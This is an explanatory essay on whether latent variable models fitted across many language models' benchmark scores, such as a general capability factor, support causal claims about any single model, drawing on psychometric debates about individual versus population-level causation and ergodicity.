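# Individual-level and population-level causal claims in measuring the capabilities of language models

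## Latent variable models, test scores and trained language models

Psychometrics is the study of using people's test answers to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or extraversion. Its central tool is the latent variable model, a statistical model that explains correlations among observed scores with one or more unobserved variables. Charles Spearman proposed the first one in 1904, after noticing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Since 2023, researchers have also fitted latent variable models to language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and ChatGPT runs on one.

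Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, which ranged from graduate-level science questions to tasks in a computer terminal. Models that scored high on one benchmark mostly scored high on the other nine. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores, which they took as strong evidence for a general capability factor. Earlier studies had also found common factors, which they read as a sign of "a common underlying intelligence". They do not say that each of the 156 models contains such an intelligence, but a reader could easily infer that every language model has a general ability inside it, that better models have more of it, and that this ability produces their answers.

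That step goes from a fact about how 156 test-takers differ to a claim about what happens inside each of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the two separate names. Psychometric g (Spearman's letter for general intelligence) is a pattern in a table of scores. Psychological g is a single capacity that causes the pattern, and Krakauer treats it as a theoretical possibility that the pattern alone does not establish. Psychologists have argued about this inference for a century, partly because they cannot directly adjust the supposed capacity in a person. Researchers can inspect a language model, alter it, copy it and test it at every stage of its training, so the missing evidence looks obtainable for language models. Specifying that evidence requires the formulas.

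### One factor, three correlations

The simplest latent variable model has a single factor:

X_ij = λ_j θ_i + e_ij

The index i stands for an examinee, the person or language model taking the test. The index j stands for an item, meaning a single question or task, or for a whole benchmark, as with the 156 benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also treats tasks as items and language models as respondents, and calls the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive.

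X_ij is the score of examinee i on benchmark j, standardized so that each benchmark has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across examinees. θ_i (theta) is the examinee's position on the latent variable, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor loading λ_j (lambda) is the expected difference in score for a one-unit difference in θ. It can vary between benchmarks but is the same for every examinee. The residual e_ij is everything else that affects the score, such as luck, errors in the answer key, or a skill that only this benchmark requires. Residuals are assumed to be uncorrelated with θ and with one another. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the same equation as x = Lf + e, which allows for several factors.

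Three benchmarks, in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, might have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on θ. Because their residuals are uncorrelated, the benchmarks correlate only through θ, and the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. The correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 between mathematics and general knowledge, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between coding and general knowledge.

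An analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Here 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, which is the square of the first loading, 0.9. A squared loading is also the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for: 81% for mathematics, 64% for coding and 36% for general knowledge, or about 60% on average. The 75% in the opening case is likewise the mean of ten squared loadings. Those loadings range from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam, to 0.943 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

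With only three benchmarks, this exercise cannot test whether a single factor fits, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth benchmark makes a test possible. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. The four benchmarks can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations within the two pairs must give the same number each time. Here 0.72 × 0.30, 0.54 × 0.40 and 0.45 × 0.48 all equal 0.216. If the three products differ in real scores, a single factor does not fit.

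Single items usually have two outcomes, right or wrong, and a straight line makes a poor formula for a probability, since it sooner or later passes 1 or drops below 0. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that deals with single items, uses an S-shaped logistic curve instead:

P(X_ij = 1 | θ_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ_i − b_j)))

The left side is the probability that an examinee at position θ_i answers correctly. The difficulty b_j is the position at which that probability is one half, and the discrimination a_j sets how steeply the curve rises there. On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, an examinee at −0.5 has a probability of 0.18, one at 0.5 has 0.50, and one at 1.5 has 0.82. The Rasch model is a special case in which every item has the same discrimination.

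Both formulas assume local independence, meaning that scores on different items are statistically independent among examinees with the same θ. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) describe latent variable analysis as a search for variables that meet this condition. In the example, the language models at θ = 1 have expected scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and their actual scores scatter around those values. Among these models, one that scores above 0.9 in mathematics is no more likely than the rest to score above 0.8 in coding, so the correlation of 0.72 disappears within this group. If some correlation remained, something besides θ would have to connect the two benchmarks, such as questions that appear in both.

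### Common cause or summary

A common cause would explain why the correlations between items disappear when the latent variable is held constant. Rain both wets the streets and brings out umbrellas, but the two are no longer correlated among equally rainy days. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, call the factor equations plus this causal interpretation the reflective model. In this model, the latent variable affects each item, which makes the items correlate.

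The equations are also compatible with a descriptivist reading, in which the factor is simply the variance that the items share, a compact summary of the data. On this reading, the factor cannot cause the shared variance, because nothing causes itself. Van Bork and colleagues compare this to the relation between boys and people, in which the boys are part of the people but do not cause them. The causal and descriptivist readings use the same equations, so they fit every dataset equally well.

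A third possibility is that the items have no common cause and instead act on each other. For example, poor sleep may drain a person's energy, low energy may hurt self-esteem, and low self-esteem may lead to brooding that disrupts the next night's sleep. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) showed in *Network Psychometrics* that such a network, built on equations physicists use for magnets, can produce exactly the same probabilities for every pattern of answers as an item response model with latent variables. Similarly, practice on code during training might improve a language model's mathematics, which might in turn help it with science questions. A good fit of a latent variable model therefore does not establish a common cause, although a poor fit counts against one.

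Van Bork and colleagues still prefer the causal reading when the aim is measurement. Without it, they argue, a researcher has no good reason to care about the shared variance more than the rest, or to assume local independence. But they require that the researcher already have grounds to think that the attribute affects these particular items. Haznitrama and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks because the field regards them as standard and because enough language models had scores on them. Those are sensible reasons for using the benchmarks to summarize performance, but fairly weak grounds for thinking that the scores have a common cause.

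### Observing a value and setting it

Correlations alone can't distinguish between some causal structures. Suppose that A causes B and B causes C, or that B causes both A and C. Van Bork and colleagues point out that any table of correlations among the three variables supports both structures equally. But if somebody changes B from outside, A will change only in the second structure.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, devised a notation for the difference. P(A | B = b) is the distribution of A among cases where B happens to be b. P(A | do(B = b)) is the distribution of A when someone sets B to b. In the first arrangement, setting B doesn't change A, so P(A | do(B = b)) equals P(A), even though A and B correlate. From here on, "intervention" always means setting a variable in this sense.

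Language models that score 95% in mathematics also tend to score high in coding, so P(coding | mathematics = 95%) is concentrated on high coding scores. If a developer trains a weak language model on the leaked answers to a mathematics benchmark until it scores 95%, the relevant quantity is instead P(coding | do(mathematics = 95%)), because memorising the answers does not improve the model's coding.

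The bar in the item response formula denotes ordinary conditioning, so the formula gives the probability of a correct answer among examinees whose ability happens to be θ. The claim that a general ability *produces* a particular language model's answers concerns P(X_ij = 1 | do(θ_i = t)) instead. It means that if we raised this one model's ability to t and changed nothing else, its answers would improve as the curve predicts. Nobody can run that experiment on a person. Enough alcohol will lower anyone's score on an IQ test, but Van Bork and colleagues note that it may affect the answers directly instead of through intelligence. The experimenter can observe intelligence only through the answers, and so cannot tell which happened.

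### Examinees, occasions and items

The formulas also leave out time. In 1946, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed picturing psychological data as a box with people along one edge, tests along another and occasions along the third. The score is then written X_ijt, where t is the occasion.

| Direction | What stays the same | Example with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Across examinees | item, occasion | 156 language models each take one benchmark once |
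| Across occasions | examinee, item | one language model answers the same question in twenty separate runs |
| Across items | examinee, occasion | one language model gets the algebra right and the geometry wrong |

Differences along the first direction are between-examinee variation, and differences along the second are within-examinee variation. For a language model, the occasions can be repeated runs, stages of training, or the same network before and after an intervention.

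Revelle, Condon and Wilt (2010), in *Methodological Advances in Differential Psychology*, list the analyses that Cattell drew from the box. An R analysis correlates tests across people on one occasion. A P analysis correlates tests across occasions within one person. A Q analysis correlates people across tests. All three can use the same arithmetic, so it is easy to forget which one produced a given factor. The factor found across the 156 language models comes from an R analysis, as do nearly all the famous factors in psychology. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, distinguish two separate traditions, one that studies how people function and one that studies how they differ. Applying a formula from the second tradition to the first requires a further assumption, local homogeneity, under which the latent variable model fitted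 across examinees holds in the same form for each of them.

A dataset with dates doesn't necessarily include repeated measurements of the same language model. Krakauer arranges scores by language model, benchmark and time, for 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Each model has one release date and at most one score per benchmark, so time here only records when a model was released. The table shows how newer language models differ from older ones, but not how any single model changes.

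When a model actually repeats a test, its scores can vary widely. Haznitrama and colleagues also had ten language models play a search game three times each. The models had to find hidden tokens and lost points for needless moves. On the easy version with pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over the three runs. An R analysis uses only one number for each examinee and benchmark, so this kind of variation becomes part of the residual.

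### When a test is valid

Whether this matters for a test depends on what one means by "valid". In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. Someone who accepts both conditions is a test realist. Borsboom argues in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that nobody can measure what does not exist, and that if the attribute exists but does not affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing. He also separates validity, which a test has or lacks, from validation, the research by which people try to find out whether a test is valid. A well-fitting factor is a piece of evidence for validation, and a test realist will want to know what else could have produced it.

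The variations in the second condition could be differences among examinees or changes within one examinee, and the distinction is important.

Two older accounts of validity set weaker requirements. In the nomological account of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955), a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to observations, and a test is valid to the extent that its scores fit that network. In the argument-based account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity is a property of the interpretation and use of scores, and depends on how well evidence and argument support them. The accounts can be partly combined. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that an argument-based case for a benchmark can include nomological networks or causal models of the attribute.

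Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl on language models. He doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. To the objection that researchers might find the capability in the network's internal parts, he answers that they have so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow things, such as particular places or addition. His answer rests partly on the current state of research, so new findings could change it.

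Most people who build benchmarks do not choose among the accounts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

### Inside a language model

Almost all of today's language models are Transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Kearns recounts that its inventors meant it for machine translation. A Transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

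The parameters are the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. The largest language models have billions of them, possibly trillions. Training sets their values, and in ordinary use they stay the same for every item on every test.

The computation passes through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. A layer's attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that a pronoun can pick up information from the name it refers to. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then transforms the list at each position separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose internals researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and about 124 million parameters.

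Activations are the numbers that the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every question. In the one-factor formula, the general ability θ_i has an index for the examinee but not for the item. Its counterpart inside a language model, if there is one, would therefore have to be a feature of the parameters, or something that the parameters produce repeatedly across very different questions, rather than a pattern of activations that appears on only one.

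A researcher who has a model's parameters can overwrite any activation during the computation, for instance with zero, and observe the effect on the answer. This is do(activation = 0) in the strict sense, and it is usually called ablation when it removes the contribution of part of the network. Outsiders cannot do this to the strongest commercial language models because the companies do not release the parameters.

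A training run produces a model's parameters, starting from random values. The network predicts the next token in a batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable, and these steps repeat, often hundreds of thousands of times. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the text. Two runs that differ only in the seed are the closest equivalent to siblings. During the run, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working language model, and developers can test it on the same benchmark as the finished one.

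## Why a model of differences between examinees does not describe any one examinee

Borsboom and colleagues argue in their 2003 article that a latent variable model of intelligence, even one that fits well, contains no information about what produced Einstein's own answers. It can support a causal claim about why he scored higher than other people, but not the kind of claim that opens their article, that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. If they are right, a general factor across 156 language models also contains no information about what produces any one language model's answers.

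### Whose probability?

Suppose the item response formula gives people two standard deviations below the mean a 0.70 probability of answering "2 + 2 = ..." correctly, and John is one of these people. In 1990 the statistician Paul Holland distinguished two ways to interpret such a probability.

On the stochastic subject reading, John's answer is partly a matter of chance, and 0.70 is the proportion of times he would get the item right over many attempts under identical conditions. On the repeated sampling reading, 0.70 describes the population of people at John's level. A researcher who kept drawing people from this population would find that 70% of them answer correctly. This could be true even if chance played no part in any one person's answer, since 70% of them might always get the item right and the other 30% always get it wrong.

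When each person answers once, both readings predict the same data. If everyone at John's level has a 0.70 probability of answering correctly, about 70% of them will be right. But a 70% success rate doesn't imply that each person has a probability of 0.70, because the same rate occurs if 70% of the group always know the answer and 30% never do. To apply the population result to John, a researcher has to assume local homogeneity, which means that the formula holds for each person.

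Ellis and van den Wollenberg (1993), in *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models*, proved that the ordinary assumptions of item response theory do not imply local homogeneity, so it has to be assumed separately. They also proved that local homogeneity is equivalent to subpopulation invariance, which means that the same formula holds in every subgroup of the population. In John's case, if some people always know the answer and others never do, the formula fails for the subgroup who know it, because their probability of answering correctly is 1, not 0.70. If everyone has a probability of 0.70, the formula holds for any subgroup chosen before the test.

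Researchers can use this equivalence to refute local homogeneity. Ellis and van den Wollenberg showed that, if the probability of a correct answer rises with the latent variable, local homogeneity rules out item bias, in which an item is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. It also rules out traits that affect only a single item. One biased item is therefore enough to refute the assumption. Confirming it is much harder, because the relevant subgroups include ones nobody could identify in advance, such as people who happen to have learned one particular fact.

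Borsboom and colleagues go further and call the assumption untestable. It concerns what John would do over a series of independent attempts, but his attempts would not be independent because he remembers the earlier ones. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who wrote a standard work on test theory in 1968, had to imagine brainwashing the person between attempts. The assumption does seem impossible to test directly in human beings, but a language model can answer the same item again without any record of the first run.

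### Einstein's intelligence as a constant

Borsboom and colleagues accept some causal readings of a latent variable. They agree, for example, that differences in intelligence between groups of people can cause differences in their expected scores. This claim meets the three criteria for a cause that they take from John Stuart Mill: the two differences go together, the difference in intelligence comes first, and without it there would be no difference in expected scores.

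They reject the claim that Einstein's position on the latent variable caused his answers. A cause has to covary with its effect, at least in some possible situation. In the one-factor formula, θ_i has no index for the occasion, so Einstein has a single value of θ. His answers may vary from item to item and from day to day, but that value stays the same, and nothing can covary with a constant. They conclude that a constant cannot be a cause, though the philosopher Naftali Weinberger later disputed this inference.

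One natural reply is that causal claims are often about what would have happened under different conditions. If someone struck a match and a house burned down, striking the match caused the fire because there would have been no fire without it, even though nobody can check. On this view, Einstein would likewise have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent.

Borsboom and colleagues ask how differences between people could support the claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. If "less intelligent" means "as intelligent as John", the evidence is that John is less intelligent and scored lower. If it means "as intelligent as a fruit fly", everyone will agree that Einstein would have failed the test, but they agree because they know how people differ from fruit flies, not because they know anything about how Einstein's mind worked. The data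 support only the claim that the score would have been lower if the researcher had drawn someone with a lower position on the latent variable instead of Einstein.

That claim is about replacing Einstein, whereas the original sentence was about changing him. Similarly, a company that replaces a language model that ranks high on the general factor with one that ranks low can expect worse results on most benchmarks, which helps when choosing a product. It doesn't follow that the first language model's results would fall in the same pattern if a researcher weakened something inside it.

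Reading a claim about a population as a claim about its members is an example of the fallacy of division. Borsboom and colleagues point out that people recognise this fallacy at once in other settings. Genetic differences may account for 90% of the variation in height, but nobody concludes that 90% of their own height is genetic. If school grades predict 30% of the variation in college success, it doesn't follow that a student could have predicted 30% of the exams she passed.

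They also describe how Einstein might answer a test item that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes down 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence. The example is a good illustration but a weak argument on its own, because something that made all of Einstein's mental steps faster or more reliable would also be missing from a list of the steps.

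A defender could answer that "intelligence" is shorthand for whatever process produces a person's answers, but then the causal claim is true but uninformative. The shorthand works for "temperature" because the same physical process lies behind every thermometer reading, whereas Borsboom and colleagues expect the process behind test answers to differ from person to person. Jane may solve an item with a strategy that John never uses. John and his equally intelligent nephew Peter may both fail an item, John because he loses track of a series of patterns and Peter because he has trouble rotating shapes in his head.

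None of this proves that intelligence has no causal role inside a person, and Borsboom and colleagues say that some other conception of intelligence might have one. But they deny that anybody could establish such a role by fitting the general intelligence model to differences between people, even if a thousand studies replicated the result.

### Why height is different

If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached the upper shelves in the library. This is surely a claim about Einstein rather than about tall people in general, yet the same reasoning might seem to rule out claims about height like this one.

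Borsboom and colleagues agree, and their explanation shows what is missing for intelligence. If an experimenter makes Einstein taller with platform shoes, he can reach the shelf, just as a taller person could in his place. The two are interchangeable for reaching shelves, so differences in height between people and changes in height within one person lie on the same dimension. Height also has a definition that does not depend on comparing people, since it can be measured by laying rods end to end.

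Borsboom and Dolan (2007), in *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, explain what would make differences within a person and differences between people interchangeable on a psychological test. Suppose Hank's score rises by 10 points between two tests, and he also scores 10 points higher than Jane. A researcher can explain both differences by the same attribute only if the same measurement equation holds for Hank and Jane and at every time. This requires equal factor loadings, residual variances and intercepts, where an intercept is the expected score of someone whose latent variable is zero. The analysis must also include people's average scores, because changes around those averages alone cannot connect Hank's improvement to his lead over Jane.

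### One population, two opposite correlations

A relationship found across people can be reversed within each person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with an example about typing from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more experience, but any one of them makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

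Imagine that a large group of people take a speed test and an accuracy test every day. A person's score on a given day is a long-run average plus a deviation for that day, and the deviations are unrelated to the averages. Across people, the averages have a variance of 9 on each test and a covariance of 7.2, since experienced typists are good at both. The daily deviations have a variance of 1 on each test and a covariance of −0.6, since anyone who hurries becomes less accurate. A researcher who tests everybody on a single day will find these values:

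- variance of each test: 9 + 1 = 10
- covariance of the two tests: 7.2 + (−0.6) = 6.6
- correlation across people: 6.6 / 10 = 0.66

The correlation within each person over time is −0.6 / 1 = −0.6. When someone scores one point above their own average for speed, their accuracy that day will be 0.6 points below their own average. A researcher who relied on the correlation across people would predict that it would be 0.66 points above. The value of −0.6 holds for every person in this population, so the researcher would get the sign wrong for all of them.

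The researcher also could not discover the mistake from that day's scores, however many people took part, because one score per person on each test gives only the sum of the two covariances. If the averages had a covariance of 6.0 and the daily deviations had a covariance of +0.6, the total would again be 6.6 and the correlation across people would again be 0.66.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out the conditions under which variation across people and variation over time must agree. He took them from the theory of ergodic processes, which has its roots in statistical physics. One condition is homogeneity, which means that every person follows the same process, with the same means, variances and covariances. The other is stationarity, which means that those quantities do not change over time. The typists meet the stationarity condition and all have the same variances and covariances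 over time, but their means differ, so homogeneity fails.

Strict homogeneity would exclude any lasting difference between people's averages. Psychologists use intelligence tests to find such differences, so it would be strange if intelligence scores were ergodic. Learning also violates stationarity. Even so, after examining a year of articles in three major journals, Speelman, Parker and colleagues reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*.

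The typists all had the same structure, but people can also differ in structure. Borsboom and colleagues report that Molenaar and his colleagues simulated this case by giving each person a different latent variable model, with one factor for one person, two for another, and so on. They then fitted a factor model across people to everyone's scores at a single time. A model with only one or two factors fitted extremely well, even when most of the people had some other structure.

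As in the typing example, the covariance across people is the covariance of their averages plus the mean of their individual covariances. Taking that mean hides how individuals differ, which helps explain how a model can fit well across people but poorly for most of them. The simulation shows that a good fit across people would not reveal this problem, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in real people.

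### Three types of construct

Because so many arrangements are possible, Borsboom and colleagues propose to classify constructs by what happens within individuals.

A construct is *locally homogeneous* if the same latent variable model explains both how people differ from each other and how each of them changes over time. Height would be locally homogeneous, and among psychological constructs, mood, arousal and anxiety may be too. For such a construct, researchers can use data on differences between people to test hypotheses about individuals.

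A *locally heterogeneous* construct has a clear structure across people but different structures within different people. For example, positive and negative feelings may be two ends of one scale for some people and two separate systems for others. When psychologists who study attitudes debated which of these structures was correct, both sides assumed the answer was the same for everyone.

A *locally irrelevant* construct differs between people but does not vary within them. If a trait is very stable, a person's repeated scores will differ only through error. Their errors on different items will be nearly unrelated, so no latent variable will be needed to explain the differences. General intelligence and the Big Five personality traits would be examples if they are as stable as psychologists usually assume, although Borsboom and colleagues note that data on daily changes in the Big Five seem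 to conflict with that assumption. A finished language model also seems to be an example, because its parameters are fixed.

A construct that is irrelevant in this sense can still be useful. Intelligence scores predict success at school whether or not intelligence varies within a pupil. But it is odd to call something real yet absent from every individual, and Borsboom and colleagues suggest treating such a latent variable as an emergent property of the population. The processes inside individuals must still produce it somehow. To show that one latent variable can arise from many distinct processes, they cite work by the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who built latent variable models from theories of how people solve test items.

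In 2003 they could not say with confidence which type intelligence, personality traits or attitudes belong to, and found this slightly embarrassing for psychology. Finding out would require testing the same people repeatedly.

### A hundred days of cognitive tests

The COGITO study in Berlin tested the same people's cognitive abilities repeatedly. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, analysed data from 101 adults aged 20 to 31, who each completed about 100 laboratory sessions over an average of 197 days. Of the 120 people who finished the preliminary tests, only 19 dropped out.

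The analysis covered nine tasks, three for each of three abilities. For perceptual speed, people decided whether two strings or pictures were identical. For episodic memory, they recalled material such as word lists and the positions of objects. For working memory, they had to, for example, keep four digits in mind while adding to them and subtracting from them. The researchers adjusted the presentation times in the memory tasks so that nobody would find them trivially easy or impossibly hard.

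For each participant, the researchers calculated how scores on the nine tasks correlated over the 100 days. They then measured the distance between these correlations and the ones across people in the preliminary tests, defined as the information lost when one set of correlations stands in for the other. If every participant had shared the structure found across people, sampling error alone would have produced an average distance of about 0.85. The actual average was 5.90, and even for the closest participant the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.93 to 4.03. The participants also differed from each other, by an average distance of 6.84.

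Much of the variation over 100 days came from practice, so the researchers also removed each person's long-term trend to isolate the daily ups and downs. They then fitted a model with a general factor, g, above the three abilities. The table gives each ability's loading on g, based on correlations averaged over participants.

| Ability | Across people | Within people | Within people, trends removed |
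|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual speed | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Episodic memory | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Working memory coincided with g in all three analyses, so differences between people and changes within a person have something in common. But the general factor was much weaker within people. On a scale where 3 means the nine tasks shared in a single dimension perfectly evenly, the result was 2.93 across people, 2.08 within them, and only 1.06 within them after removing the trend of improvement across tasks. That left little sign that a person was generally smarter on some days than on others.

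To measure the gap more practically, the researchers made about 90,000 predictions, estimating each person's score on each task and day from the other eight tasks. The predictions were most accurate when they used the person's own correlations. After the researchers removed the trends, using the correlations across people was, for almost all tasks, no better than guessing the person's own average every time, and sometimes worse.

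Schmiedek and colleagues offer several explanations. Genes differ between people but not within them, and a good home may promote many abilities over the years, so that they correlate across adults even if they do not rise and fall together from day to day. People may also shift effort from one task to another on some days and back on others. Performance on the two tasks would then correlate negatively within the person, while practice slowly improves both. The researchers couldn't check this explanation about effort because they lacked data on motivation for individual tasks.

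Repeated testing also changed what some of the tasks measured. The speed tasks' correlation with the speed scale of an established paper-and-pencil test fell from 0.58 before the 100 days to 0.28 afterwards. Even so, practice seems an unlikely explanation of the mismatch for most participants. If it were the explanation, the individual structures should have moved closer to the structure across people at the end of the study, but they were further from it, with an average distance of 9.77, or 14.08 with trends removed.

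A stronger objection is that correlations shrink when the latent variable varies little, even if the measurement equation stays the same. Mathematics and coding benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72 when θ has a variance of 1. If θ had a variance of only 0.05 within one examinee, with the same loadings and residual variances, the correlation would be 0.12. The general ability of healthy young adults may not change much in six months, and that alone would weaken the g factor in each person's data without violating local homogeneity.

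But a smaller spread of g would not by itself produce the pattern in the table. The abilities' loadings on g would have fallen or stayed at 1.00, whereas the loading of episodic memory rose from 0.54 to 0.82. Together with the large differences between participants, this rise makes cognitive performance look locally heterogeneous, at least for these nine tasks and this age group.

### Moods, heartbeats and a reply

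Fisher and colleagues looked for the same gap in emotion and physiology, using six existing datasets in which people had answered questions or worn sensors many times. In one, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The researchers calculated correlations over time for each person. They also formed cross-sections, each with one rating per person, and calculated the correlations across people in each cross-section.

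Depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71 across people and 0.40 within individuals, with individual correlations ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. Fear and avoidance had average correlations of 0.46 across people and 0.23 within individuals, and in some individuals the two were unrelated. This could matter in therapy, since exposure treatment for phobias assumes that less avoidance will mean less fear.

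The average correlations across and within people agreed fairly well in four of the nine comparisons in the article, all of which concerned the correlation between positive and negative mood. In one dataset, that correlation was −0.50 across people and −0.58 within them. But in every comparison, the correlations for individuals varied more than those for cross-sections, by a factor of 2.09 to 4.

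That ratio exaggerates the gap, because all the cross-sections in a dataset drew on the same people and were bound to have similar correlations. Sampling error is a better basis for comparison. With about 130 ratings per person and a true correlation of 0.47, the average for depressed mood and loss of pleasure, chance alone would give the individual correlations a standard deviation of about 0.07. The observed standard deviation was 0.23, or 0.22 after the researchers removed the influence of earlier ratings, so chance can't explain most of the differences between individuals.

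It is less clear whether they show that mood is locally heterogeneous. Borsboom and Dolan point out that an attribute can relate differently to other attributes in different people. Adults shrink slightly with age, so height and weight correlate positively over time in those who lose weight and negatively in those who gain it, but a tape measure still measures height in both groups. Similarly, a questionnaire could measure worry equally well in two people even if worry goes with depressed mood in only one of them. COGITO is stronger evidence of local heterogeneity because its correlations were between tasks meant to measure the same abilities.

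Fisher and colleagues also wrote that findings about groups generalize to individuals only if the processes are ergodic. Adolf and Fried objected to "only" in a reply letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They argued that groups and individuals may agree once a researcher has accounted for the ways in which people differ or change, and they called this conditional equivalence. In the typist example, once a researcher subtracts each person's average from their daily scores, the remaining deviations correlate at −0.6 both in the pooled data and in every individual. The objection is correct, and it makes the failure of strict ergodicity much less alarming. But researchers have to know which differences to remove, and in the typist example they also need more than one day of scores per person.

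Adolf and Fried mention random assignment of treatments as another way to connect differences between people to effects within a person. In a drug trial, randomization balances even unobserved differences between people. If the drug's effect is stable over time, the result then applies within the average person. It need not apply to everyone, since a drug that helps half of the patients by 2 points and harms the other half by 1 point has an average benefit of 0.5 points that no patient experiences. Randomization also does not help with general intelligence, because researchers cannot assign it.

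## Whether a cause of differences between examinees must also act within one

In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues held that differences in intelligence can cause differences in people's scores, but that no one's intelligence causes that person's own answers. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause* (2015) that these two claims are incompatible within Judea Pearl's framework of interventions. Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) restates this argument and replies to it.

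Weinberger starts from a rule in Pearl's framework that a cause in a population must also be a cause in some part of it. He takes the smallest part to be a single person. Anyone who thinks that variation in general intelligence, g, causes variation in IQ scores must then accept claims about individuals, for example that John's scores would change as the g-factor model predicts if somebody changed his intelligence. On Borsboom's account, only locally homogeneous constructs, which work the same way between people and within each person, would then have a causal interpretation.

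The rule is sound for average effects. Suppose a course raises the average score of four people by 2 points. It may have raised each score by 2 points, or one score by 8 and the others by nothing, but it must have changed at least one person's score.

Correlations don't follow this rule, since they can disappear within every part of a population, as the one between umbrellas and wet streets does among equally rainy days. A correlation can also hold in every part of a population but disappear in the whole. *Simpson's Paradox*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Weinberger and Jan Sprenger, gives an example in which treated and untreated patients have the same success rate (20 of 40 and 6 of 12). Yet the treated patients do better among both men (8 of 13, against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). The association disappears in the whole group because men do better than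 women and make up a larger share of the untreated group.

However, the rule only guarantees an effect in at least one person, who need not be John. Local homogeneity requires everyone's scores to respond with the same factor loadings, and the rule doesn't guarantee that either. Weinberger's argument therefore excludes a cause that acts in nobody, but it allows one that acts strongly in some people, weakly in others and not at all in John.

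In a footnote, Borsboom questions the step to single persons, noting that the index i in the formulas may refer to a subpopulation, as in the repeated sampling reading. He doesn't develop the point, and it seems to help only if the subpopulation's membership can change. If the same hundred people answer a question twice and the number of correct answers rises from 70 to 80, at least ten of them must have changed their answers.

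### Moving John or moving everyone else

Borsboom's main reply is that a position on a latent variable is relative to a population. An IQ of 115 means that someone scored one standard deviation above the population mean, and nobody could check this by scanning that person's brain or timing their nerve fibres. Similarly, if g has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "John's g is 1" means only that 84% of people are below him.

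Whether John smokes, by contrast, doesn't depend on anybody else. He could smoke even if he were the last person on Earth, so an intervention that sets smoking to "no" has to act on John. But if everyone else died, Borsboom argues, a claim about what John would score with a lower g would become meaningless, because g describes differences between people, and there would be none left.

Suppose John's g is 1 and a researcher wants to set it to 0, written do(g = 0). The researcher could lower John's intelligence by one unit, or leave John alone and raise the population mean μ from 0 to 1 while the standard deviation σ stays at 1. The second operation would put John at (1 − μ)/σ = (1 − 1)/1 = 0. Borsboom considers both operations legitimate, since the statistical model defines John's value only by his place in the population. He adds that the test score must then be relative too, for example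 a z-score, which is the distance from the mean in standard deviations.

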